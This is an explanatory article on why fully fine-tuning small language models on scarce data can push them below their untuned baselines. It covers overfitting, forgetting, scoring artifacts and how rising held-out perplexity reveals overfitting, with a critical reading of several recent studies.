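# Why fully fine-tuning a small language model on little data can leave it worse than untuned, and how overfitting shows in perplexity

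## What is being compared: the untuned model and the fully fine-tuned one

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers usually pretrain it on a very large and general body of writing, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on examples of one particular task, such as solving arithmetic problems or continuing a sonnet. Fine-tuning normally makes a model better at its task, but a small model tuned on few examples sometimes does worse on unseen material than it did after pretraining alone. "Small" here means up to about 3 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and most of the evidence concerns models with fewer than 1 billion.

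### How training works

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Stanford's *Default Final Project*, a course handout in which students build the 2019 model GPT-2, shows the name "Chris" splitting into "C" and "hris". Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining repeats this prediction over real text and adjusts the weights so that the token that actually followed gets a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct tokens:

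$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ tokens, and the loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability is one in a hundred. Perplexity, the other common measure, is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both.

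A pretrained model can attempt many tasks without fine-tuning. In zero-shot prompting, the prompt contains the question but no worked examples, and the pretrained model's score is the zero-shot baseline. Few-shot prompting puts a handful of worked examples before the question. Neither method changes the model's weights, so few-shot prompting provides a second baseline that a fine-tuned model should beat but sometimes doesn't. In *The Fine-Tuning Trap*, Nair and Tao (2026) trained five small models on mathematics problems and report that the smallest, SmolLM2-135M, with 135 million weights, did better with five worked examples in the prompt than with full fine-tuning.

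Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and can change all of them. The training program computes the loss on a batch of examples, say eight, and uses the gradient to determine whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that loss. It then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each shift is called an update, and the learning rate controls how far the weights move. An epoch is one complete pass over the training examples. Szep, Rueckert and colleagues (2026) survey the usual settings for scarce data in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data*. Learning rates typically range from 0.000005 to 0.00005. Two or three epochs are often enough, and 20 to 25 can help when examples are very few, provided training stops early enough to prevent overfitting.

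Many studies compare full fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank matrix product that is added to them. LoRA trains far fewer parameters, and some researchers recommend it for small models because they think it does less damage.

A model can memorise what it trains on, so researchers divide their examples into three splits. They use the training split to update the model's weights and the validation (or development) split to make choices along the way, such as which epoch's weights to keep. They don't use the test split until those choices are final. "Held-out data" means the validation and test splits. *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of mathematics problems in Bangla, uses these three splits.

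### How little is "little data"

At the low end, Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned the 124-million-weight GPT-2 on 131 of Shakespeare's sonnets and kept 12 for validation and 12 for testing. At the upper end, Nair and Tao used 10,000 mathematics problems, which they describe as a simulation of scarce resources. Even that is small by the standard of the survey by Szep and colleagues, who estimate, from tasks like translation and summarisation, that full fine-tuning becomes worthwhile somewhere between 100,000 and 1 million examples.

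Sonnet 5, printed in the Stanford handout, has 104 words. Counting punctuation, line breaks, and words like "o'ersnow'd" that break into several pieces, a sonnet comes to perhaps 150 tokens, so the 131 training sonnets contain about 20,000. The model has 124 million weights, or about 6,000 for every training token. In pretraining, tokens outnumber weights, often by more than 100 to one for modern small models, according to Nair and Tao. With batches of eight, Feng and Yang needed 17 updates to get through the poems once and about 510 for the full 30 epochs. At 0.7 seconds an epoch, training took around 20 seconds on their hardware. The model processed about 600,000 tokens in total, made up of the same 20,000 repeated 30 times.

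The imbalance is milder for the 10,000 mathematics problems. If a problem with its solution averages 250 tokens (a guess), the training set holds 2.5 million tokens, and a model with 135 million weights still has more than 50 weights per token.

These ratios mean that a model has ample room to memorise its examples. It may still not memorise them or get worse, because its weights start from useful values and a low learning rate keeps them close to those values. Feng and Yang compare their training recipes with one another but not with untuned GPT-2, so we can't tell from their sonnet run whether tuning helped. They also measured sonnet quality on the 12 validation poems. Picking the best of 30 epochs on 12 poems and then reporting its score on the same 12 would overstate the model's quality somewhat, since an epoch comes out best partly by luck.

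### Four ways to end below the baseline

A tuned model can do worse than the untuned one for different reasons, which call for different remedies. The table shows how to recognise each reason.

| What went wrong | Sign |
|---|---|
| Overfitting | Training loss is low; held-out loss rises |
| Poor optimisation | Training loss itself stays high |
| Forgetting | The trained task improves; other tasks fall |
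| Changed answer format | The gap shrinks or flips when someone rescores the same outputs, or asks for the answers in another form |

A second experiment by Feng and Yang clearly shows overfitting. GPT-2 had to judge whether two questions from Quora meant the same thing. After 40 epochs on 2,830 examples, the training loss was 0.033 and the validation loss was 0.770. A model that always gave "yes" and "no" equal probability would have a loss of 0.693, so the tuned model's probabilities on new pairs were worse than even odds, although its preferred answer was right 78.7% of the time. The final losses alone show only a gap between training and validation, but a validation loss above 0.693 at that accuracy had almost certainly been lower earlier in training. With 283,000 examples and eight epochs, the training loss was 0.200 and the validation loss was 0.280.

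Unlike overfitting, poor optimisation leaves the training loss high. When Nair and Tao fully fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, the training loss levelled off near 0.82, while LoRA brought it to about 0.74. Accuracy on OrcaMath, the problem set that supplied the training examples, fell from 6.0% to 4.8%. Nair and Tao attribute failures of this kind to catastrophic forgetting, but the results in the table suggest another cause, because accuracy fell on the trained task itself. Overfitting also seems unlikely, since a model that fits its training examples poorly has not memorised them. The full run used a learning rate one tenth of the LoRA run's, which may simply have been too low.

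Full fine-tuning can cause drastic forgetting. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), GPT-2 was fully fine-tuned on CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relations. Its perplexity on the puzzle answers fell from 34.1 to 1.1, close to the minimum of 1. On WikiText-2, a standard sample of Wikipedia prose, its perplexity rose from 24.4 to over 1,000. Whether the fine-tuned model is better or worse than the untuned one depends on which test one cares about.

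The fourth row concerns the scoring, not the model's ability. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) tuned several larger models to reason in Greek. They found a commonsense deficit of 3.0 points against the untuned model, and a deficit appeared in all 12 tuned versions. When they asked the same 300 questions again with a prompt that requested only a letter, the tuned model scored 1.7 points higher than the untuned one. These models had at least 20 billion weights and were trained with LoRA, but the error does not depend on model size.

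A small shortfall may have none of these causes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the examples and the starting values of the LoRA matrices. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, against 77.2 for the untuned model. A single run could therefore have shown anything from almost no harm to serious harm. Most studies of small models run each configuration once.

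### What makes a baseline fair

The two models' scores are comparable only if both come from the same test, with the same prompt, the same method of extracting answers and, for loss or perplexity, the same tokens counted.

*How Small Can You Go?* (2026) is a good example of the first condition. It tests eight models, with 270 million to 8 billion weights, on extracting merchant details from financial transactions. The researchers scored each model before and after LoRA tuning under two prompts, using the same decoding settings, evaluator and 1,213 records. Before tuning, six of the models scored better with one prompt and two with the other. The tuned model scored higher in all 16 matched comparisons, by between 0.208 and 0.921 on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1.

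Giving both models the same prompt can still favor the tuned one. Szep and colleagues note that tuned models can lose accuracy when the test prompt differs from the training prompt, so researchers naturally test with the training prompt, which may suit the untuned model poorly. The safest course is to score the untuned model with both that prompt and one that suits it, and to report both scores.

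Answer extraction distorts the comparison more. Most benchmarks use a short program to find the final answer in the model's text, and an untuned model often puts its answer where the program can't find it. In *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers*, Strozzi (2026) scored the untuned Qwen3.5-4B at 0 out of 200 on a test where 167 tasks required a line beginning with "ANSWER". When a second language model judged the answers instead, the pass rate was 85%. The missing line can't fully explain the zero, since a language model already judged the other 33 tasks. Strozzi had also run one baseline, for the 0.8-billion-weight model, through different software from the tuned version. The baseline came out too low and led to a wrong conclusion in an earlier version of the paper.

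Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured the effect using stored outputs, with no new training. A 7-billion-weight model and its successor, which developers had trained further by reinforcement learning, answered 500 science questions. The measured gain was 30.6 points when the extractor read only answers inside a LaTeX box, but 9.8 points on the same text when it also accepted a sentence such as "The correct answer is B".

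Models learn an answer format very quickly. *WildSci* (2026) trained a model on multiple-choice science questions, and a program could extract an answer from 89% of the model's responses by the fifth training step and from about 95% within 20 steps. A strict extractor therefore usually favors the tuned model, so a study that finds harm from tuning under strict scoring has, if anything, understated that harm. The Greek case shows that a strict extractor can also favor the untuned model.

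Some published baselines are suspect for this reason. Nair and Tao, who score by exact match, report that the untuned Qwen2.5-0.5B gets 35.6% on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school problems, but 2.3% on SVAMP, whose problems are mostly shorter and easier. Weak arithmetic would be unlikely to produce that pattern, but an extractor that misses the answers on SVAMP would produce it.

Loss and perplexity depend on which tokens are averaged, so the two models can be compared only if both averages include the prompt or both leave it out. A sonnet in Feng and Yang's data has a three-line prompt and an eleven-line continuation, and an average over all fourteen lines will differ from an average over the continuation alone. Fine-tuning software usually counts only the answer tokens, though Szep and colleagues report that including the prompt can help generalisation when instructions are long and examples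 are few. The amount of preceding text also matters, because a token near the start of a window has little before it to predict from, so short windows tend to raise any model's perplexity. *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (2022) computed perplexity over windows of 512 tokens for documents joined end to end, and over 50 tokens for single documents.

The last thing to match is the point in training at which the fine-tuned model is scored. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) compared the zero-shot perplexity of models from 117 million to 280 billion weights with the lowest perplexity that full fine-tuning reached on each of three datasets. That minimum shows whether full fine-tuning can help at some point in the run, but it hides any overfitting after the best point. A study that scores the weights after a fixed number of epochs will include the effects of that overfitting, and will report more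 failures from the same training.

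## Evidence from models under one billion parameters

Nair and Tao make the most direct claim that full fine-tuning harms very small models, and they advise against it for any model with fewer than 500 million weights. Some of their tuned models score below their baselines, but most of the drops amount to a handful of questions. Other experiments with models of about the same size found much larger drops, as well as large gains.

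### Five models and 10,000 mathematics problems

The 10,000 training examples came from OrcaMath, a collection of word problems with written solutions. Nair and Tao trained each of their five models by full fine-tuning, by LoRA and by DoRA. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that splits each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction, trains the magnitude freely and applies LoRA to the direction. The learning rate was 0.00002 for full fine-tuning and 0.0002 for both adapters. They reasoned that adapters need larger steps because they start from zero, while full fine-tuning needs smaller ones to preserve what the model had already learned. All runs used batches of 64 and a learning rate that declined along a cosine curve. The adapters had rank 8, which keeps the added matrices small.

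The tests were OrcaMath itself, GSM8K, SVAMP and MATH, a set of competition problems. The scores are percentages of answers that matched exactly.

| Model | Test | Untuned | Full | LoRA | DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | OrcaMath | 6.00 | 4.80 | 6.00 | 6.40 |
| | GSM8K | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.67 | 1.36 |
| | MATH | 5.56 | 5.84 | 5.34 | 5.54 |
| | SVAMP | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| SmolLM2-360M | OrcaMath | 11.50 | 9.20 | 14.80 | 15.20 |
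| | GSM8K | 4.20 | 3.80 | 6.50 | 7.10 |
| | MATH | 6.10 | 6.00 | 6.80 | 6.90 |
| | SVAMP | 3.50 | 2.10 | 5.20 | 5.80 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | OrcaMath | 25.00 | 35.60 | 36.00 | 35.80 |
| | GSM8K | 35.63 | 38.59 | 39.27 | 39.35 |
| | MATH | 24.26 | 22.52 | 26.00 | 25.42 |
| | SVAMP | 2.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| OLMo-1B | OrcaMath | 7.00 | 10.40 | 6.80 | 6.60 |
| | GSM8K | 1.21 | 4.02 | 3.49 | 2.50 |
| | MATH | 5.84 | 5.12 | 5.64 | 5.46 |
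| | SVAMP | 1.33 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2B | OrcaMath | 18.50 | 24.20 | 22.10 | 22.80 |
| | GSM8K | 15.20 | 19.80 | 18.50 | 18.90 |
| | MATH | 10.10 | 11.50 | 11.20 | 11.40 |
| | SVAMP | 12.40 | 18.20 | 16.50 | 16.80 |

Full fine-tuning lowers OrcaMath accuracy in both SmolLM2 models. It raises Qwen2.5-0.5B's OrcaMath accuracy by more than ten points but leaves its SVAMP accuracy at zero. It improves Gemma-2B on every test, and by more than either adapter does. Nair and Tao see a threshold in model size in these scores. They think a model below it has too few weights to take an unrestricted update without losing earlier knowledge, and that LoRA prevents this loss by restricting the update.

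In the few answers the paper prints, the fully fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M often repeated one step of a calculation twenty times or more and made arithmetic errors such as 15 + 7 = 30. The untuned model and the adapter versions didn't get stuck in these loops.

### Checking the numbers

Nair and Tao give neither test sizes nor margins of error, but the test sizes can be inferred from the percentages. Every OrcaMath score for SmolLM2-135M, Qwen2.5-0.5B and OLMo-1B is a multiple of 0.2, which fits a test of 500 questions. Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues (2025) used 500 OrcaMath questions in *LOFT*, a paper on another variant of LoRA. The three models' other scores fit 300 questions for SVAMP, 5,000 for MATH and the standard 1,319 for GSM8K.

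If those sizes are right, SmolLM2-135M got 30 OrcaMath questions right before full fine-tuning and 24 after, a drop of 1.2 percentage points. Two equally able models scoring at this level, each tested on 500 questions, would typically differ by about 1.4 points through chance alone (one standard error). A paired test would be more sensitive, since both models answered the same questions, but even that would reach the usual 5% threshold only if the tuned model had lost six correct answers and gained none. On GSM8K both versions got 19 right, and on MATH the tuned one got 14 more. Across all four tests, the tuned model answered 338 of 7,119 questions correctly and the untuned model 331. These results do not show the collapse that Nair and Tao describe for models of this size.

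SmolLM2-360M provides better evidence, because full fine-tuning lowered its score on all four tests while LoRA and DoRA raised it on all four. But some of its scores can't come from the same tests. An accuracy of 11.5% on 500 questions would mean 57.5 correct answers, and none of its SVAMP scores corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 300. Gemma-2B's scores have the same problem, and tests of 1,000 questions would fit both models. If the tests were that size, SmolLM2-360M's drops on OrcaMath and SVAMP would each be a little under two standard errors, so full fine-tuning more likely than not harmed the model, but a repeat run could well give a different result.

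Full fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-0.5B's score on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, from seven correct answers to none, a large drop in percentage terms but a small number of answers. LoRA and DoRA also lowered the score, to three and four. The scoring program probably missed most of the untuned model's answers, and the printed samples suggest that it may have missed the fully tuned model's too. In those samples, the DoRA-tuned model puts four hash marks before its final answer and the fully tuned model puts three. The difference may be a misprint, but a scorer that looks for exactly four would give the fully tuned model zero even if its arithmetic were correct. Nair and Tao instead conclude that full fine-tuning destroyed the model's safety training, which SVAMP doesn't measure.

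The same model also had a less noticeable fall on MATH, from about 1,213 correct answers to 1,126, or roughly two standard errors, while both adapters improved. This is probably the best evidence of harm in the table, because the test is large and the untuned model did reasonably well on it. The model also gained 3.7 standard errors on OrcaMath, so it improved on problems like its training examples and got worse on harder ones.

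Models tuned with adapters can also score below the untuned baseline. On OrcaMath, OLMo-1B scored 7.0% untuned (35 questions correct), 6.8% with LoRA (34) and 6.6% with DoRA (33). A loss of one or two questions is weak evidence of harm, and the six-question fall in SmolLM2-135M isn't much stronger.

#### What the training records suggest

Overfitting can't explain the result for SmolLM2-135M, since its training loss stayed high. Nair and Tao blame instability, because the gradients were larger in full fine-tuning. But the gradient norm adds up contributions from every trainable weight, so it should be larger in full fine-tuning, which trains far more of them. Gradient size also fails to predict the outcome in their own runs. The norm was between 2.5 and 5.0 when they fully tuned OLMo-1B and between 1.7 and 2.5 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, yet the fully tuned OLMo reached a lower training loss than its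 adapters and beat them on OrcaMath.

The training may instead have used too few updates as well as too low a learning rate. Nair and Tao tried one learning rate per method and don't state the number of epochs. They report that fully tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B took 10,289 seconds at 0.92 samples a second. That is about 9,500 samples, or one pass over the data, and around 150 updates with batches of 64. The speed is strangely low for eight H100 processors, though. Feng and Yang, on the same type of chip, processed about 650 question pairs a second with the smaller GPT-2. If Nair and Tao's figure is actually in batches a second, the training made 60 passes. One pass seems likelier, because 60 should have lowered the training loss much further. A sweep of learning rates would show whether the small models needed larger steps or more of them.

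The size threshold is also unsettled. Nair and Tao put it at 200 million weights in one figure, 300 million in the abstract and about 500 million in the list of contributions. Results from five models in four families can't establish a threshold, because the families also differ in pretraining data and design. The remaining evidence is a plausible sign of harm in the 360M model and a mixed result in Qwen2.5-0.5B, both from single runs at one setting.

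### Larger losses from long reasoning traces

A much clearer failure appears with a different kind of training text. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned nine models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Such solutions run to thousands of tokens because R1 tries an approach, checks it and often starts again. Before this fine-tuning, the nine models had already been trained to follow instructions and could solve some of the test problems with short, direct solutions. The scores below are averages over three tests, MATH500, AMC23 and AIME24.

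After fine-tuning on 8,000 examples, Gemma3-1B's score fell from 24% to about 6%, and even Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 50% to 45%. Larger models needed fewer examples to recover. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its untuned score after 16,000 examples, and Qwen2.5-1.5B was slightly above its own after 32,000. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma3-1B had still not recovered after 220,000 examples, scoring 11% and 15%, compared with 14% and 24% untuned. AIME24 has only 30 questions and AMC23 only 40, and each counts for a third of the average, so chance could more easily explain Qwen2.5-0.5B's three-point loss than Gemma3-1B's nine-point loss.

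Luo and colleagues attribute the damage to the length of the answers. In the Qwen models, the share of responses with some kind of self-checking rose from below 5% to around 75% after the first 8,000 examples. For the 1.5B and 3B models, those responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than the rest. The models had learned to recheck their work without getting better at the calculations.

A model that is weak at arithmetic has more chances to make a mistake in a long answer. If it gets each step right 98% of the time and never repairs an error, it will finish ten steps correctly 82% of the time and sixty steps 30% of the time. Rechecking doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake again. In one printed example, the untuned Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated a sum as 11,440 in a few lines. The version tuned on 8,000 examples added 50 to 11,250 and got 11,290. It repeated the mistake each time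 it rechecked the calculation, and settled on 11,430 after more than 5,000 tokens.

Luo and colleagues wrote 400 problems that needed only 5 to 15 simple operations, to test arithmetic separately from the rest of mathematics. The results followed the same pattern. Qwen2.5-7B lost 30% of its accuracy after the 8,000-example run, while its answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, and accuracy recovered with more training data. Since the problems need no special knowledge or choice of strategy, this is good evidence that the new style of answering did much of the harm, though it doesn't rule out some damage to the model's underlying arithmetic.

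The recovery with 220,000 examples didn't come from more updates. That run made about 3,400 updates (two passes in batches of 128), while the 8,000-example run made 4,000 (four passes in batches of 8). But the batch size grew along with the data while the learning rate stayed at 0.00005, so the small runs used much noisier gradients. That noise may have caused some of the damage at 8,000 examples, and a run with 8,000 examples and larger batches would test this.

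This experiment could detect harm more easily than Nair and Tao's because Gemma3-1B started at 24%, while a model that starts at 6% on a test has little accuracy to lose. The larger difference is in the training text. OrcaMath solutions are short, and a small model can imitate them without changing how it works through a problem. Training on the long traces replaced a method that suited the small models with one they couldn't carry out, and even a model with 14 billion weights wasn't fully protected from this when examples were few.

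### Gains on Wikipedia text

GPT-2 has 124 million weights, fewer than any model in Nair and Tao's study, yet full fine-tuning halved its perplexity in the experiment by Tastan and colleagues. They trained it for one epoch on WikiText-2, whose training split has about 2 million words of Wikipedia prose, probably a similar amount of text to 10,000 mathematics problems. They used a learning rate of 0.0002, ten times the rate Nair and Tao chose for full fine-tuning, and batches of 64. They then repeated the experiment with GPT-2 Large, which has roughly 800 million weights, in batches of 32.

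| WikiText-2 validation perplexity | GPT-2 | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.38 | 38.87 |
| Full fine-tuning | 29.51 | 19.42 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 34.80 | 19.78 |
| LoFT, rank 4 | 31.75 | 19.26 |

Full fine-tuning lowered the loss by about 0.7 nats per token in both models. In the smaller one, it beat LoFT, the adapter method that the paper introduces, and the six other adapters that Tastan and colleagues tried. If full-rank updates were inherently unstable below some model size, they should have failed in this model. In GPT-2 Large, full fine-tuning reached the lowest training perplexity but had slightly higher validation perplexity than LoFT, which Tastan and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. Its validation perplexity was still far below the untuned model's.

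The untuned scores are suspiciously high, however. OpenAI's original report on GPT-2 gave perplexities of about 29 and 20 for these two models on the same corpus without fine-tuning, almost exactly the scores that Tastan and colleagues reached after fine-tuning. WikiText-2 has unusual formatting, with spaces around punctuation and a placeholder for rare words, and OpenAI undid some of this before scoring. Short text windows could also raise the untuned perplexity. So a good part of the gain is probably adjustment to the layout of the text, and the halving is a poor measure of how much better the model became at predicting English. The comparison with LoRA avoids this problem because all the tuned models had the same chance to adjust.

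Better formatting also explains much of the improvement that *How Small Can You Go?* found in extracting merchant details, although it used LoRA rather than full fine-tuning. The largest gain went to Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose untuned F1 score can't have been above 0.079. After tuning, a program could read at least 95.8% of every model's outputs. That is useful to anyone who needs machine-readable output, but it doesn't show that the model understands transactions better.

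The gains can disappear where format matters little. *CLASS-IT* (2025) took BabyLMs, small models pretrained on roughly as much language as a child encounters, and instruction-tuned them on conversations and lectures. The tuned models had seen more data than their pretrained versions but didn't consistently beat them. Instruction tuning helped somewhat when the models were then fine-tuned on a specific task, but showed little sign of benefit on zero-shot tests of grammar and factual knowledge. The researchers suggest that it considerably shifts the output probabilities of such small models, which matters for tests that compare the probabilities of correct and incorrect sentences.

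### An earlier collapse without labels

Full fine-tuning had already pushed a larger model below its baseline in 2022, under a training objective that made failure easy. In *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2022) wanted to improve T0-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, on tasks for which they had questions but no answers. They gave the model each question in several wordings and trained it to give the same answer to all of them. Agreement across wordings is a reasonable substitute for correctness as long as the model's answers still depend on the question, but the model can also reach perfect agreement by giving the same answer to every question.

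When all the weights were free to change, the tuned model scored below the untuned one on all 11 datasets, and on almost all of them it gave practically the same prediction for every example. On Story Cloze, where the model chooses between two story endings, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 51.5%. On COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, it fell from 78% to 54%. Some of the other drops were tiny because the untuned model's accuracy was already close to chance.

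The collapse came late in training, so Zhou and colleagues looked for a way to stop before it. They tracked Fleiss' kappa, a measure of how far agreement exceeds what the overall frequency of each answer would produce by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is the observed agreement between wordings and $\bar P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the model starts giving mostly one answer, $\bar P$ rises, but $\bar P_e$ rises with it, and kappa falls. Zhou and colleagues kept the weights from just before kappa began its steady decline. With that change alone, full fine-tuning beat the untuned model on six datasets, tied on one and lost on four. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the kept weights scored 75.8%, compared with 64.6% for the untuned model and 59.6% for the weights at the end of training.

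LoRA didn't reliably prevent the collapse. Without the stopping rule, it beat the untuned model on four datasets and did worse on seven, including WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to, where the score fell from 69.2% to 36.5%. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in ordinary supervised training. LoRA badly damaged the general abilities of instruction-tuned Qwen models, even with very small datasets and relatively few steps.

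The T0 experiment is weak evidence of how often supervised fine-tuning fails, because training on correct labels would have penalised a model that always gave the same answer. It does show that evaluating only at the end of a run can miss a much better model from the middle of it.

### Few-shot prompting as a rival

If a few worked examples in the prompt do as well as fine-tuning, there is no reason to risk changing the weights. Nair and Tao claim that five-shot prompting does better than fine-tuning in SmolLM2-135M, but their results table has no row for it. They support the claim with a single problem, which the model answered correctly (72) with the five-shot prompt, while the fully tuned model repeated itself and answered 24. The problem is the first in GSM8K's training split, so the model may well have seen it in pretraining. The claim could still be true, because on OrcaMath the prompted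 model would only have to match its own zero-shot score of 6% to beat the tuned model's 4.8%, which is again a difference of six questions.

In 2023, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues made a more careful comparison in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, using OPT models that ranged from 125 million to 30 billion weights and shared the same pretraining data. They gave both methods 16 labelled examples and repeated each comparison with ten different samples. They fine-tuned for 40 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001. The tasks included RTE and MNLI, which poses the same kind of question as RTE about sentences from many sources.

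Fine-tuning the 125-million-parameter model scored 3 points higher than prompting it on RTE and 7 points higher on MNLI. Those figures use the epoch that scored best on the same questions used for the comparison, which favors fine-tuning because prompting has no such choice among 40 versions. When Mosbach and colleagues chose the epoch by its score on a separate, deliberately tricky dataset, prompting led by 1 point on RTE and fine-tuning led by 3 points on MNLI. On a third task, the Quora question pairs, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models, counting all sizes, did better than always giving the more common answer.

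With 125 million weights and 16 examples, fine-tuning and prompting perform similarly, and neither does well. Fine-tuning didn't do serious harm relative to prompting, which counts against the idea that a full update necessarily ruins a model of this size. But the study has no zero-shot scores, and small models often make poor use of examples in a prompt, so matching the prompted model doesn't show that fine-tuning improved on the untuned one.

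The gains from prompting are also limited. OPT's context holds at most 2,048 tokens, too few for 32 examples from RTE, whereas fine-tuning can use every available example. The model also has to process the examples again with every new question. Tastan and colleagues quote earlier OrcaMath results for two much larger Llama models. Five worked examples raised accuracy from 7% to 8% in one model and from 23% to 27% in the other, while training adapters on 200,000 problems raised it to 15% and 29.2%.

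Combining the two methods may be worse than using either alone. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) proves this for a simplified transformer with linear attention, which predicts a number from a list of inputs. Suppose the correct output is $\theta^\top x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the inputs $x$ have covariance $\Sigma$. When training adjusts all the weights to minimise the error without examples, the error with examples in the prompt gets worse, even on the task that the model has just learned. As the number of examples grows, it approaches

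$$\sigma^2 + \theta^\top \Sigma\, \theta$$

which is the error of a model that answers zero every time. In the paper's numerical illustration, the tuned model has an error of 0.1 without examples and an error approaching 1 with many. Real language models are far more complicated, so the size of the effect may not carry over. For anyone comparing the methods, though, it is a reason to test a fully tuned model with no examples in the prompt, since a few-shot test could make successful tuning look like a failure.

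## How overfitting appears in perplexity

Most of the results so far are accuracy scores, which change only when an answer flips from right to wrong or back. Loss and perplexity respond to every change in the model's probabilities, so they often show overfitting before accuracy does. But they can also get worse while most of the model's predictions improve.

### The cost of a confident mistake

The loss $L$ averages a cost of $-\ln p_i$ for each correct token, so perplexity can be written as a product:

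$$\mathrm{PPL} = e^{L} = \left(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n\right)^{-1/n}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave the correct token at position $i$. A model that always split its probability evenly among four tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 4.

Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens. A single very small probability lowers a geometric mean much more than an ordinary average. The loss on a token is 0.105 nats when the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, 1.386 at 0.25 and 6.908 at 0.001. Raising one correct token's probability from 0.25 to 1 reduces the total loss by 1.386 nats, while lowering another's from 0.25 to 0.001 adds 5.5, so it takes four such increases to offset one such drop.

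Suppose an untuned model gives every correct token in a held-out text a probability of 0.25, so its perplexity is 4. After fine-tuning, it gives 0.9 to 80% of the correct tokens and 0.001 to the other 20%. The new loss is

$$0.8 \times 0.105 + 0.2 \times 6.908 = 1.466$$

and the perplexity is $e^{1.466}$, or about 4.33. The tuned model scores worse than the untuned one, yet it is right far more often. If each model picked tokens at random according to its own probabilities, the untuned one would pick the correct token 25% of the time and the tuned one 72%. The bad fifth of the tokens accounts for 94% of the tuned model's loss. With a probability of 0.01 on those tokens instead of 0.001, the perplexity would be 2.73, well below the untuned model's, although the model would still get nearly all of them wrong.

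Training leads to mistakes like these because a model that already predicts its training tokens correctly can keep lowering the loss by raising their probabilities, from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999. It carries the same confidence over to new text, where some of its predictions are wrong. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that networks can overfit the log loss without overfitting accuracy, and *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) traced the effect in an image classifier. Late in training, the average test loss rose only because of the images the network misclassified, while the loss on correctly classified images was still falling.

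*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama3-8B on multiple-choice questions about facts the model already knew. Its test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, while its confidence kept rising. When the facts were new to the model, accuracy and confidence rose together.

### From falling loss to rising loss

Before fine-tuning, the training and held-out losses are about equal because the model has trained on neither set. Both fall during the first updates as the model learns the vocabulary, layout and style that the two sets share. Later, most of the remaining gains come from learning details of particular training examples, which don't help on other text. The held-out loss reaches a minimum and then rises while the training loss continues to fall. If training continues long enough, the held-out loss may rise above the untuned model's loss (the zero-shot line).

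In *LiFT*, Shukla, Khanna and colleagues (2026) recorded most of this sequence for GPT-2 on WikiText-2. They trained parts of three of the model's twelve layers, roughly 16 million of its 124 million weights, at a constant learning rate of 0.0001. The perplexities follow the same course, although this is not full fine-tuning.

| Epochs | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untuned) | 35.84 | 35.60 | 34.51 |
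| 1 | 21.71 | 22.93 | 22.38 |
| 10 | 14.32 | 23.26 | 22.82 |
| 15 | 12.20 | 24.58 | 24.23 |
| 20 | 10.56 | 26.22 | 25.92 |
| 25 | 9.24 | 28.13 | 27.89 |
| 30 | 8.21 | 30.00 | 29.78 |
| 35 | 7.31 | 32.60 | 32.43 |

Most of the benefit came in the first epoch. Test perplexity could have reached its minimum anywhere between the first epoch and the tenth, since the paper reports no scores in between. By epoch 35, it was 45% higher than after one epoch, but still 6% lower than the untuned model's. If the loss had kept rising at the pace of the last five epochs, the tuned model would have become worse than the untuned one at around epoch 40.

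A model can be well past its lowest held-out loss and still be better than it was before tuning. A researcher can show that a run has overfitted by comparing its final held-out loss with its lowest, but needs the untuned model's loss on the same text to show that tuning has made the model worse. Many published curves begin after the first epoch and omit the untuned loss, so readers can use them to identify overfitting but not to tell whether the model ended up worse than it started.

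Shukla and colleagues blur this distinction. They use validation data to correct an overfitted model and report a 12.5% improvement over "the baseline GPT-2", which in this comparison is the model after 35 epochs. The correction lowered its test perplexity from 32.43 to 28.38, still much worse than the 22.38 that ordinary training reached in one epoch.

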